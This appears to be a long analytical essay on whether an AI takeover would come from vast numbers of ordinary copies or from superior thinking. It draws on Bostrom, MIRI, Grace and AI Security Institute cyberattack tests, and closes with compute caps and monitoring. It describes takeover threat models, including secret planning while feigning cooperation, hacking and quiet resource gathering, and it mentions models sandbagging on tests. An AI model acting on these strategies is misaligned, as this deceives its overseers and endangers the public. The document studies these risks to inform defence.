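Even with enough equipment, a thousand researchers do not make discoveries a thousand times as fast as one. They repeat each other's work, compete for the same promising problems, and turn to worse ideas when others are already working on the best ones. Economists call this "stepping on toes". A common model makes research output proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, a million copies of an AI produce only a thousand times as much as one copy, because the square root of a million is a thousand.

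Published estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Studies that measured research inputs by labour tended to give higher estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, starts from an estimate of about 0.4 for human labour on the chess program Stockfish. It multiplies this by 0.35, because labour grows less than proportionally with spending, to get 0.14 for money spent on software research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75.

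| Value of λ | Source | A million copies count as | Copies needed for ten times the output of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Average in Sequeira and Neves | 16 | 100,000 |
| 0.4 | Stockfish, in *GATE* | 251 | 316 |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 31,600 | 22 |
| 1 | No loss at all | 1,000,000 | 10 |

On these figures, a million copies might be worth anything from a small office to a large research organisation. The range is wide partly because research also slows down as people use up the easy discoveries, which economists call "fishing out". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that this is hard to distinguish in historical data from the effect of having too many researchers. Applying these studies to a millionfold increase in copies also means extrapolating far beyond the growth in human research staffs that they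 observed. Copies could share what they know and so avoid repeating each other's work, but because they think alike, they might also all have the same idea at the same time.

A dispute under *Superintelligence 5* shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. One commenter counted the significant advances in science and technology on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, and concluded that adding more now achieved almost nothing. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the early experiments had been fairly simple and that each later one was much harder, because the simple ones had been done. He also asked whether anyone believed that science would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size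 in the 1700s. The researcher's answer seems better, since the commenter's counts would be the same whether extra scientists achieved almost nothing or the remaining problems had become harder.

Chan and colleagues consider a similar cut, and say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if researchers were ten times fewer or slower. The cut in speed would be worse. If λ is 0.5, a tenth as many researchers would still produce about 32 per cent of the output, whereas the same researchers at a tenth of the speed would produce 10 per cent. Increases in speed also matter more than increases in numbers. At λ = 0.5, it would take a million ordinary copies of a researcher to match one who became a thousand times faster, because the faster researcher does not duplicate his own work. He would still run out of easy discoveries, and would do so sooner because he works faster.

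A low λ does not rule out rapid progress if the copies are improving themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the formula

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly discoveries become harder. Suppose that AIs do all the research on AI software, and that their effective number *S* rises in proportion to the quality of the software *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, a hundredfold improvement in the software would make further growth about 1.6 times as fast. With β = 0.6, growth would fall to about 63 per cent of its earlier rate.

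Chan and colleagues cite estimates of a related quantity, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if these returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below it. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If the returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The estimates rest on little data, and the calculation leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments. Still, the calculation somewhat supports Bostrom's claim that a large number of ordinary thinkers could eventually build a better thinker, even if they worked inefficiently.

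### Trying many times

Making many attempts helps most when only one has to succeed. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. An observer who saw only the successful answer might think a much cleverer mind had produced it. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, it takes about three million attempts to reach the same 95 per cent, and if the chance is zero, no number of attempts helps.

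When an AI fails at a task, it is often hard to tell whether its chance of success is tiny or zero. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. It might lack something those tasks require, or it might only need many more tries.

Making many attempts also helps only if the AI can recognise success. Someone trying combinations on a safe knows he has the right one when the door opens. But suppose a model produces 300 answers, of which 3 are right, and its checking procedure accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. It will accept about 15 wrong answers along with the 3 right ones, so an answer picked at random from these will be wrong five times out of six. A program that either runs or crashes is easy to check, but a plan for deceiving a government is hard to check without trying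 it, and a failed attempt may warn the government. An AI that could make thousands of quiet attempts to break into poorly watched computers could not expect as many attempts at an open revolt.

The figure of 95 per cent also assumes that the attempts are independent, and attempts by copies of one model may not be. Suppose two models each try 10,000 problems once and get 1 per cent of them right. The first has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the second always solves the same hundred and never the rest. With 300 attempts at each problem, the first would solve about 9,500, and the second would still solve a hundred. Real models fall somewhere between the two. Developers can make the attempts more varied by adding randomness or giving copies different instructions, but this may not remove an error that all the copies learned in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face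 never corrected their shared mistake about the marking.

More attempts can raise a model's score on hard problems, as results from September 2026 on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set illustrate. On a fixed budget, one new model solved 2 of the set's 68 problems, and earlier models had solved none. Across all its attempts, at far greater cost, the new model reportedly solved 5. The extra spending therefore more than doubled its score but left 63 problems unsolved. The earlier models' scores of zero do not prove that the problems were beyond them. A model with a 4 per cent chance of solving each problem would have about a 6 per cent chance of failing all 68, and one with a 1 per cent chance would fail them all about half the time.

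### Costs that double with every step

Many searches become exponentially harder as the problem grows. If each further step doubles the work, a machine that is a thousand times faster gets only about ten steps further, because 2^10 is 1,024, and one that is a million times faster gets about twenty. DragonGod therefore expects little from scale, and thinks a superintelligence could have far more computing power than people but be able to work out only a little more.

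The technology writer Ramez Naam has used a similar argument against the idea that AIs could rapidly improve themselves. He thinks the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the mind's intelligence. If it rises with the square of the intelligence, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure presumably comes from the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70 per cent of 2.

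In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen answers Naam's calculation by pointing out that an AI could always copy itself and get a second mind just as intelligent at almost no cost. The broader argument from complexity assumes that the important problems really are that hard, that solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly larger rewards, and that these rewards do not add up to much over time. Gwern thinks most of its premises are false or doubtful.

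The theorems about hard problems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, the time needed to guarantee the shortest route grows enormously with the number of cities. But by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the best possible one, a difference too small to matter to a delivery company. *10 quick takes about AGI* also argues that the theorems concern exact and fully general solutions, and concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI.

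This argument goes a little too far, because computational complexity is, as one critic observed, a decent rough guide to how hard a problem is in practice. Sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. Approximation doesn't help with every problem either. It works for planning a route, where an extra 0.05 per cent hardly matters, but not for guessing a password, which has to be exactly right. Gwern's answer is that an intruder can change the problem. Instead of breaking a code, spies have stolen the keys, tampered with computers in the post and exploited bugs in the surrounding software.

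Better thinking differs most from more thinking when it changes the problem. Trial division finds the factors of 8,051 at the 23rd prime. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97 without trying a single division. The number of trials grows quickly for larger numbers, while the trick stays just as short whenever the two factors are close together. How long a search takes depends on the method, and a thousandfold increase in speed is a poor substitute for a better one. But a large number of ordinary thinkers, each trying something different, might find the better method, and once one copy had found it, the rest could use it too.

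Gwern also argues that a small lead can decide a contest. Based on their ratings, the chess engine Komodo would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Gwern treats this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, which gives Komodo about a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Some of the 94 per cent would come from draws, but a modest advantage still becomes a large one when it can be used repeatedly. Gwern also compares humans with cats. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, transformed the planet.

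Humans' extra neurons may have made new sorts of thinking possible, so the comparison with cats is not evidence that quantity alone is enough. The argument about small leads is stronger, but it applies only to contests with many rounds in which one loss is not fatal. Business, propaganda and computer security fit that description quite well. But an AI that people shut down after its first serious defeat would have no more rounds in which to benefit from a small lead.

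The UK's AI Security Institute tested AI agents with different token budgets on a simulated company network in which a complete attack took 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59 per cent. Bigger budgets therefore kept helping, but each further gain took many times more tokens than the last, as DragonGod would expect. Even if every tenfold increase in budget had improved GPT-4o's result by 59 per cent, it would have needed about 6,000 times as many tokens to match the newer model.

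In these tests, a better model improved results far more than a bigger budget did. This does not mean that the better model had an advantage in kind, since a human expert could carry out the whole attack. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made four independent attempts would have about a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so the agent faced no consequences for failing, and nobody could learn from its failed attempts.

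### One champion, fifty thousand opponents and a missing knight

A chess game offers some evidence about whether numbers can make up for less skill. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people did, and they voted on each move, usually with a day to decide. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but the game was close, and he said he had never put so much effort into one.

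Few of the voters could have lasted long against Kasparov on their own, but together they nearly held him to a draw. They did well partly because they had expert advisers and learned to listen to one of them, Irina Krush, a strong fifteen-year-old player who supplied much of the best analysis. A crowd of 50,000 equally weak players with nobody to follow would probably have lost much sooner. The pace also helped, since the voters had a day for each move, which gave them time to compare analysis.

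Skill can make up for a lack of resources, as chess engines show when they play with a handicap. In January 2016 Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, and gave him a different head start each time, such as an extra pawn. It drew three and won the last. Later engines have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. An AI might similarly overcome opponents who began with more money and equipment. Skill can't make up for every disadvantage, since an engine with only a king would lose to any competent player.

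The chess engine's strength comes from speed as well as the quality of its thinking. It judges positions well, but it also examines millions of them while its opponent considers a few dozen. Looking further ahead in chess gets exponentially harder, yet this much searching, with good judgement about where to search, was enough to make engines too strong for any human to beat.

Chess also leaves out most of the advantage that speed would give in a real conflict, because the players take turns. A mind that thinks 50 times faster than Kasparov still has to wait for him to move, but outside chess it could often act again before he replied. In Monster chess, a variant where White has only a king and four pawns but makes two moves every turn, Black has a full set of pieces and still struggles to survive.

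## Arguments that rest on AI thinking better than any human

Karnofsky's AIs need millions of copies, a lot of hardware and somewhere to hide it. An AI that thought much better than any human might not need most of that. It could start as a single system on rented servers if it found a way to turn a little money and access into a great deal of power. It would also be harder to stop, because people can't prepare for a particular attack they haven't thought of. *The Fate of the Gorillas* (2024) distinguishes "faster" intelligence, which does what people could conceivably do themselves, from "stranger" intelligence. Writers who expect an AI to outthink humanity often describe it as very strange, but their arguments don't usually require it to be that strange.

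The claim that such an AI would need few resources is an assumption. A cleverer system may take far more computing power to run than an ordinary one, which would make it as easy to notice as a large population of copies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the best chess programs beat everyone even when they run on a laptop. This offers some support for the assumption, but a chess program only has to be good at one thing.

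### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine that surpassed people would soon have "cognitive superpowers", and he lists six. The judgements in the last column of the table are rough, and depend on how well each task divides among many workers and how easily a worker can tell whether an attempt succeeded.

| Superpower | What the AI could do with it | Could many ordinary experts match it? |
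|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Redesign itself to think better | Possibly, but more slowly |
| Strategising | Reach distant goals against clever opponents | Doubtful, since plans are hard to test |
| Social manipulation | Talk people into helping it | Yes for reaching millions of people, less clearly for persuading one who is on guard |
| Hacking | Break into computers and use them | Largely |
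| Technology research | Invent weapons, robots or means of surveillance | Largely, given time and equipment |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to pay for everything else | Yes |

Bostrom's takeover story starts with intelligence amplification, because an AI that is good at improving itself can acquire the other five superpowers. It then plans in secret, perhaps while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly once it is too strong for secrecy to matter. In the terms used earlier, its advantage is infeasible and unforeseeable, because people cannot match its results in time or foresee its plan. The advantage need not be incomprehensible, since nothing in the story requires a thought that humans could never understand. A large enough difference in degree could therefore produce it.

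*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post from 2018, objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do nearly everything a human mind can do, a single quantity like an IQ score, and skill at prediction and planning. An AI that could do everything people do would plausibly have all six superpowers. But Bostrom's picture of explosive self-improvement needs a single quantity for the AI to increase, and its abilities might instead be a mixture of separate skills. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several skills at once, and that a few factors might account for most problem-solving.

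This is a good objection to the claim that the first superpower would quickly bring the other five. It is weaker if the AI's makers have already given it several of them by training it to write software, do research and earn money.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI

The sixth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is titled "We'd Lose". According to *Resources for Chapter 6* in the book's online supplement, the chapter answers people who think an AI could not threaten anyone from inside a computer, would need impossible technology, or would take a long time to gain a decisive lead.

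Another part of the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, gives a reason to expect a sudden improvement in the quality of AI thinking. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and at some point our ancestors crossed a threshold to general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if this could happen to humans, it can probably happen to AIs. They admit that nobody knows how far away the threshold is. A model three or four times larger might cross it, or crossing it might take an entirely different design and another decade.

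A threshold like this would make the advantage look like one of kind, since a modest increase in size would bring abilities that the smaller system lacked. But Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that people would lose does not depend on a threshold, because they also hold that strong superiority in one or two respects, such as speed, might be enough. The threshold would mainly affect how much warning people get.

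Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *The Problem* gives a short version of the case. As a "minimum floor", MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, living through about 192 years in each week of ours. It then adds that digital minds should also be capable of "qualitatively better thoughts". The floor is a matter of speed and numbers, although every scientist in the nation is brilliant. MIRI expects the AI to win through better technology, as a modern army would against one from the eleventh century. Qualitatively better thoughts would make the AI's victory more certain, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

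These arguments matter more once the AI has to test its inventions. MIRI concedes that a civilisation 10,000 times faster could not develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car 100 times faster would not let anyone shop for groceries 100 times faster. But it argues that good thinkers need fewer tests. Software developers try several designs a day, whereas designers of space probes plan carefully, run cheap simulations and do few expensive tests. An AI could approach every project the way those designers approach a space probe. It might also choose to work with very small machines or engineered microbes, because experiments on them are quicker.

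This reply is partly right, but the designers of space probes rely on decades of earlier tests, in which many rockets exploded. An AI would have all those results too. It might have few relevant results for a weapon unlike anything people have built, and it is hard to say how much simulation could replace them.

MIRI also claims that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as, or very soon after, it can do the task at all. Critics on LessWrong pointed out that this is false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and a commenter sympathetic to MIRI's case agreed that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic". Go fits the claim best. In about a year, AI went from never having won a match against a professional to beating the best players every time. Chess programs took roughly four decades to go from amateur level to beating the world champion. If AI took a long time to pass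 through the human range, people would have years of experience with AIs about as capable as themselves. One critic thought that even three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely.

### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen goes furthest in describing what superior thinking might look like. He assumes an AI that outperforms humans in most domains, and expects it to have abilities that would seem "near-magical" today, much as many human abilities are incomprehensible to other primates. His example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and no expert expected. He asks readers to imagine such insights a trillion times over, in many subjects. He adds that physics, chemistry, economics and computational complexity would still constrain the AI.

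Nielsen's argument is about "recipes for ruin", by which he means cheap and easily made technologies that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an AI for a deadly virus and for help in releasing it. The comparison with primates suggests an advantage that people could never understand, but a recipe that a cultist can follow is within human understanding. It only has to be something that people would not have discovered soon by themselves, and Nielsen says that an AI might rapidly find recipes that would otherwise have taken centuries. This is the infeasible sense of "kind" again, and a great deal of ordinary research might find such recipes too. Nielsen notes that anyone who can make one such mind can make a million and run each of them a thousand times faster.

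Nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, and if none exists, even the best thinking won't find one. Scientists have found some possibilities worrying enough to stop pursuing, such as mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of ordinary ones and which might escape the immune defences of many species. Nielsen thinks the danger exists even if AIs never turn against people, because people could use the recipes on each other, though that would be a catastrophe rather than a takeover. An AI that used such a recipe to take over would also have to keep itself running afterwards.

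### Attacks that nobody has listed

A grandmaster who cannot predict a chess engine's moves at least knows all the legal ones. MIRI argues that real life is worse, because people could anticipate a hundred different attacks from a superintelligence and still miss nearly all the possible ones. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Manheim distinguishes between a superintelligence that might be bounded, like superhuman chess, and one that might grow until nobody could understand it at all. Even a bounded superintelligence could be dangerous, since a plan that defenders understood only afterwards would still have worked.

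MIRI adds that an AI could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to succeed. A large population of ordinary experts could do the same. But a better thinker might also attack in ways that no defender had considered, and precautions against its other attacks would not stop these.

An attack that nobody foresaw can still fail. A burglar who discovers a new way into a house has to get the television out past the neighbours. An AI with a brilliant plan would probably still need money, electricity, laboratories or people's help, and defenders might notice it acquiring these without knowing what they were for.

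### Ants, chimpanzees and a medieval lord

People who expect a very powerful AI often point out that humans build computers and send things into space while other animals can't, and conclude that the range of possible intelligence must be wide. The question is whether the gap in intelligence between humans and other animals also explains the gap in their power.

The way humans treat ants is a poor guide to how an AI takeover would go. People destroy ants' nests when they build roads, which illustrates how a far more capable species can do harm through indifference. But people have never got rid of ants, and would probably fail if they tried, because ants are small, numerous and spread over most of the world. Ants also never controlled anything that people had to take from them, whereas humans would control the power stations at the start of a conflict with AI.

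Chimpanzees are closer to us, and their future does depend on what humans decide. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post its writer calls "underinformed musings", the writer looks for the same pattern among other animals. Chimpanzees are cleverer than lions and leopards but do not dominate them, and the big cats quite often kill chimpanzees. The writer finds no general rule that the smartest animal in an area controls it, and suggests that some qualitative divide separates humans from other animals. The writer thinks there might be another such divide between humans and AI, but sees no reason to be 90 per cent confident of it.

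This seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it makes the chimpanzee comparison less useful to people who think any lead in intelligence is enough to make AI dangerous. If only one gap in intelligence between animals ever brought control of the planet, being somewhat cleverer usually brings much less. The comparison supports a fear of AI only if AI's lead would resemble that gap rather than the one between a chimpanzee and a leopard.

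Wentworth's technologist, who makes gunpowder while a medieval lord looks on, knows more than the lord but doesn't have a better brain. MIRI's modern and eleventh-century armies also differ in knowledge rather than brains, although the modern army's technology would decide the battle. Both comparisons leave out how the stronger side got its technology. The modern army depends on factories, oil refineries and centuries of other people's discoveries, and its civilisation developed these with no eleventh-century enemy nearby. An AI would have to build its technology in a world full of people who could interfere.

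### Brains and accumulated culture

If the armies differ only in what their societies have learned, perhaps humans and apes do too. The economist Brad DeLong, in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful*, summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people are not much smarter than other apes but mature more slowly, so their brains stay flexible for longer and can absorb a huge amount of culture. Readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* added some of Henrich's evidence. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory. European explorers often died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked local knowledge. Small societies that became isolated sometimes lost technologies such as boats.

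The timing also favours culture as the explanation for human power. One reader put the origin of our species at around 200,000 years ago and the start of farming at around 12,000 years ago. If so, people lived without farms, cities or writing for about 94 per cent of their history. They were already the same species then, so innate intelligence can hardly explain why their power grew so much in the last 6 per cent.

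Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from other people's discoveries and cooperation. Grace concludes that an AI that was only as smart as a human would, by itself, be in Alice's position.

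One reply is that something let humans accumulate culture in the first place. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home does not learn arithmetic as a child does. A modest change in the brain may have made culture possible, and culture may then have produced the rest of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. This seems right, and it is compatible with nearly everything Henrich says. It means that a small mental difference can have enormous effects, but in this case the effects took many generations and many people to develop.

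In a conversation from late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would meet a similar threshold. Ngo had once been convinced that AI's abilities would take off quickly because human abilities had, by the standards of evolution. He changed his mind after looking into the details, because the human takeoff was partly caused by a sharp cultural shift that will not recur when people train AIs. Yudkowsky answered that AIs have advantages humans lacked, since people can run more and more of an AI but cannot join brains together or grow them on demand. He also thought it naive to expect a smooth story for AI merely because nobody knows the details yet, since human history contained a strange threshold and AI's history will probably contain some too.

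Ngo also argued that culture was a sharp threshold for humans because they had no other intelligent species to learn from, but that AIs develop among people, who will do whatever the AIs cannot, so each new ability should make less difference when it arrives. This is a good reason to expect gradual effects while AIs and people work together. It is less reassuring about an AI that no longer needs people, because it could then stop cooperating.

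Ngo also said that it was difficult in 2021 to make a neural network perform better by giving it more computing power while it ran. Later evidence supports Yudkowsky on this point. In the AI Security Institute's tests, agents with larger token budgets got further into a simulated network.

AIs already have much of human culture, because they learn from what people have written. One commenter doubted that a modern language model would have been much use in 1950, even with the right hardware, because there was no internet to train it on. An AI would therefore start with Bob's library, which partly answers Grace's comparison. Grace thinks AIs are probably better than people at extracting information from it, but she points out that they might still lack knowledge that people pick up from habit and apprenticeship, as well as the legal rights and social position that let Bob use what his society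 has built.

The culture objection is also an argument against a further difference in kind. One commenter argued that a species either accumulates knowledge across generations or does not, so AI could only do faster what people already do. Another commenter in the same discussion imagined someone who wakes for one day a month while everyone else carries on. That person would be lost after a few waking days, even though society would be only about thirty times faster, which is purely a difference in degree.

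### Whether the cleverest win

Grace doubts that greater intelligence reliably brings power even within a single society. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Mensa, the organization for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than their voters. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI might have none of them.

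The usual answer is that humans are too alike for these comparisons to mean much. Grace replies that people differ widely in some skills, such as chess, where the best players are far above the worst. But a wide range in chess does not show that people differ as widely in the skills that bring power. The income figures do show that a moderately clever AI would be unlikely to rule the world through cleverness alone, but there is no data on what would happen far outside the human range.

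Grace also thinks that people confuse an individual's achievements with a society's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. Suppose it took 300,000 person-years of work. A single mind working at 10,000 times human speed would need 30 years to do that much. If MIRI's small nation had a million scientists working at that speed, it would need about 16 minutes. However, most of the people on the real project were building and running factories, which no amount of thinking would have replaced. So to match a society, a single system that thinks better than any human would also need either speed and numbers or an idea that made most of the work unnecessary.

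Companies are already more capable than any individual, pursue goals that differ from those of most people, and seek power, yet governments and other organisations mostly keep them under control. Grace concludes that an argument for doom proves too much if it applies equally well to companies. This is a strong objection to arguments from numbers, but a weaker one to arguments from superior thinking, because people devise a company's plans and can leak its secrets or refuse to go along.

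Being cleverer also doesn't help in some contests. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel will beat a more rational opponent. Nuclear threats can work the same way, so a government that was sure to retaliate might deter an AI that understood the situation perfectly. However, a clever enough opponent might avoid the contest or sabotage the other side beforehand.

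### Room for improvement above human level

An AI can greatly outdo people only at tasks where people fall far short of the best possible performance. Grace calls this gap headroom. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and nobody will design a fork that is twice as good. Other tasks have little headroom because they are too hard. For example, an AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Headroom is greater where people use clumsy methods or where thinking is the main limit on progress.

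Grace imagines a case in mathematics where several people can solve a problem of difficulty 9, but no one can solve a 10. An AI that solves a 10 is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it has surpassed all of humanity in that respect, because adding more mathematicians who can solve a 9 does not help.

Suppose an AI company published hundreds of mathematical papers by one of its models, including claimed solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Some might come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the paper's claim. Mathematicians outside the company would have to referee any results without formal proofs before accepting them.

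If the main results held up, they would be good evidence that it is possible to be better at mathematics than the best human mathematicians. People could still follow the steps, so the results would not be evidence that an AI can have thoughts that people can't. They would also be little evidence about takeover, because there is no program that checks a plan to deceive a government the way Lean checks a proof.

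### Plans that reach far ahead

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related objection in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They expect AI to outdo people by a wide margin at tasks with clear goals and quick feedback, but not at long-range strategy, because the world is so unpredictable that extra computing power soon stops helping. They add that people could use AIs with short-term goals as tools, which would give them most of the advantages of an AI with long-term goals.

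Suppose that errors in a political forecast double every month. A forecaster whose picture of the present was a thousand times more accurate could predict only about ten months further ahead, since ten doublings make 1,024. An AI would face this limit too, but it might not need to predict that far ahead. A chess engine finds a good move, waits for the reply and calculates again, without having to foresee the end of the game. An AI could likewise spend years acquiring money, access and allies, which are useful for almost any later plan, and decide what to do with them when an opportunity came.

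The point about tools is harder to answer. Grace agrees that AI should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. She thinks an AI acting for itself would keep some advantages, such as a smoother connection between its skills, but that these matter most for quick, small tasks. Having to stop and get out a calculator hardly matters when someone is making a large decision. Defenders might therefore be nearly as capable as an attacking AI, provided they could trust their tools and the tools were about as good as the attacker.

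The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the danger lies in power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence does not automatically bring power. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills would be very useful in a takeover. If an AI outdid professionals at winning debates or raising money for charity, the prediction about persuasion would be less certain but not refuted, since giving to charity is not obviously against anyone's interests. An AI might also not need exceptional persuasion if it could pay people, or find a few who already sympathised with it.

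### A superintelligence that turns out to be weak

Contributors to LessWrong have also discussed whether a superintelligence could exist and still be weak. It would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, but the tasks that bring power would leave little room to do better than humans, or would depend on things that thinking cannot speed up. Grace describes such a world in her section on headroom. Advertisements improve, but people soon get better at resisting them. Brilliant prosecutors face brilliant defence lawyers, and science advances quickly for a short time before the remaining problems become hard again.

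Nobody can rule this out. If it is true, a single clever system with few resources is much less frightening, but many such systems might still take over. As Grace says, AIs with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but AIs with the total ability of a million human civilisations probably could.

Someone might reply that a weak superintelligence would only postpone the danger, because a stronger one would follow, perhaps 20 years later. One commenter explained that this doesn't move sceptics because, if progress is slow, what happens in 20 years will depend on what people do in the meantime, and they will have had time to learn how to control AI. The commenter thought such sceptics would worry only if someone showed that superintelligence could arrive suddenly, or that it would differ so much from earlier systems that experience with them would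 not prepare people for it.

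## What the distinction changes for defence and regulation

A precaution that stops one kind of AI attacker can miss another, though either might be deadly. A government that expected an attack by hundreds of millions of copies of an expert-level AI would want to know where the world's chips were, while one that expected a single superhuman strategist would worry more about how far companies let their best model's intelligence grow.

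### Limiting computing power

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train an AI and to run it. He wants the caps to keep AI from becoming too powerful and from operating too quickly. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through those companies, partly with security features built into the chips.

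A cap on the computing power used to run AI directly limits how many copies can run and how fast. Suppose no operator may use more than 10^20 operations a second. At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations a second for each copy, that allows a million copies at human speed, or 20,000 at 50 times human speed. But if the number of operations needed to run a copy fell tenfold a year, the same cap would allow a hundred million copies at human speed after two years, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering it.

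Such a cap would do much less to restrain the strategist. Even if one strategist needed 10,000 times as much computing power as a copied expert, a hundred of them would fit under the cap. A cap on training would do more, since models have generally improved as developers trained them with more computing power. But better methods weaken this cap too. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after three years developers could do with a fixed amount of computing power what once took 27 times as much.

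Governments can protect a lead in quality in other ways. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment. He also wants to block China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and secret methods, and crack down on distillation (training a model on a better model's output). The controls on chips and data centres mainly limit how many copies a rival could run, while the other measures limit how good the copies would be. An AI trying to set itself up outside its maker's control would face similar obstacles, because it would need its own weights and chips to run them on.

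According to The National, Amodei has also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to train later ones. This would slow any attempt by copied experts to build a strategist. A 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the AIs could think. But the wait would not limit how much each generation improved on the last.

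### Watching for warning signs

Large numbers of AIs need chips, buildings and electricity, and people can look for all three. Aguirre wants companies to measure and report their computing power in a standard way, which would make unexplained use easier to spot. However, the largest groups of AIs would probably run in their makers' data centres, where heavy use is normal. An inspector could see that a data centre was busy without knowing whether all the AIs were working for customers.

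A single strategist might need little hardware, so the warning would have to come from tests of what it can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the test material before, so the company built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

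A clever model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls "sandbagging". The framework, which OpenAI uses to decide which abilities need extra safeguards, suggests finding ways to bring out the model's real ability or assuming a cautious upper limit on it. That limit would be hard to estimate for a model cleverer than its testers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of being tested, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

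### Reviewing an AI's work

Human reviewers cannot keep up with an AI that is fast or runs in many copies. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens, so reading all of that output would take about 120 million full-time reviewers.

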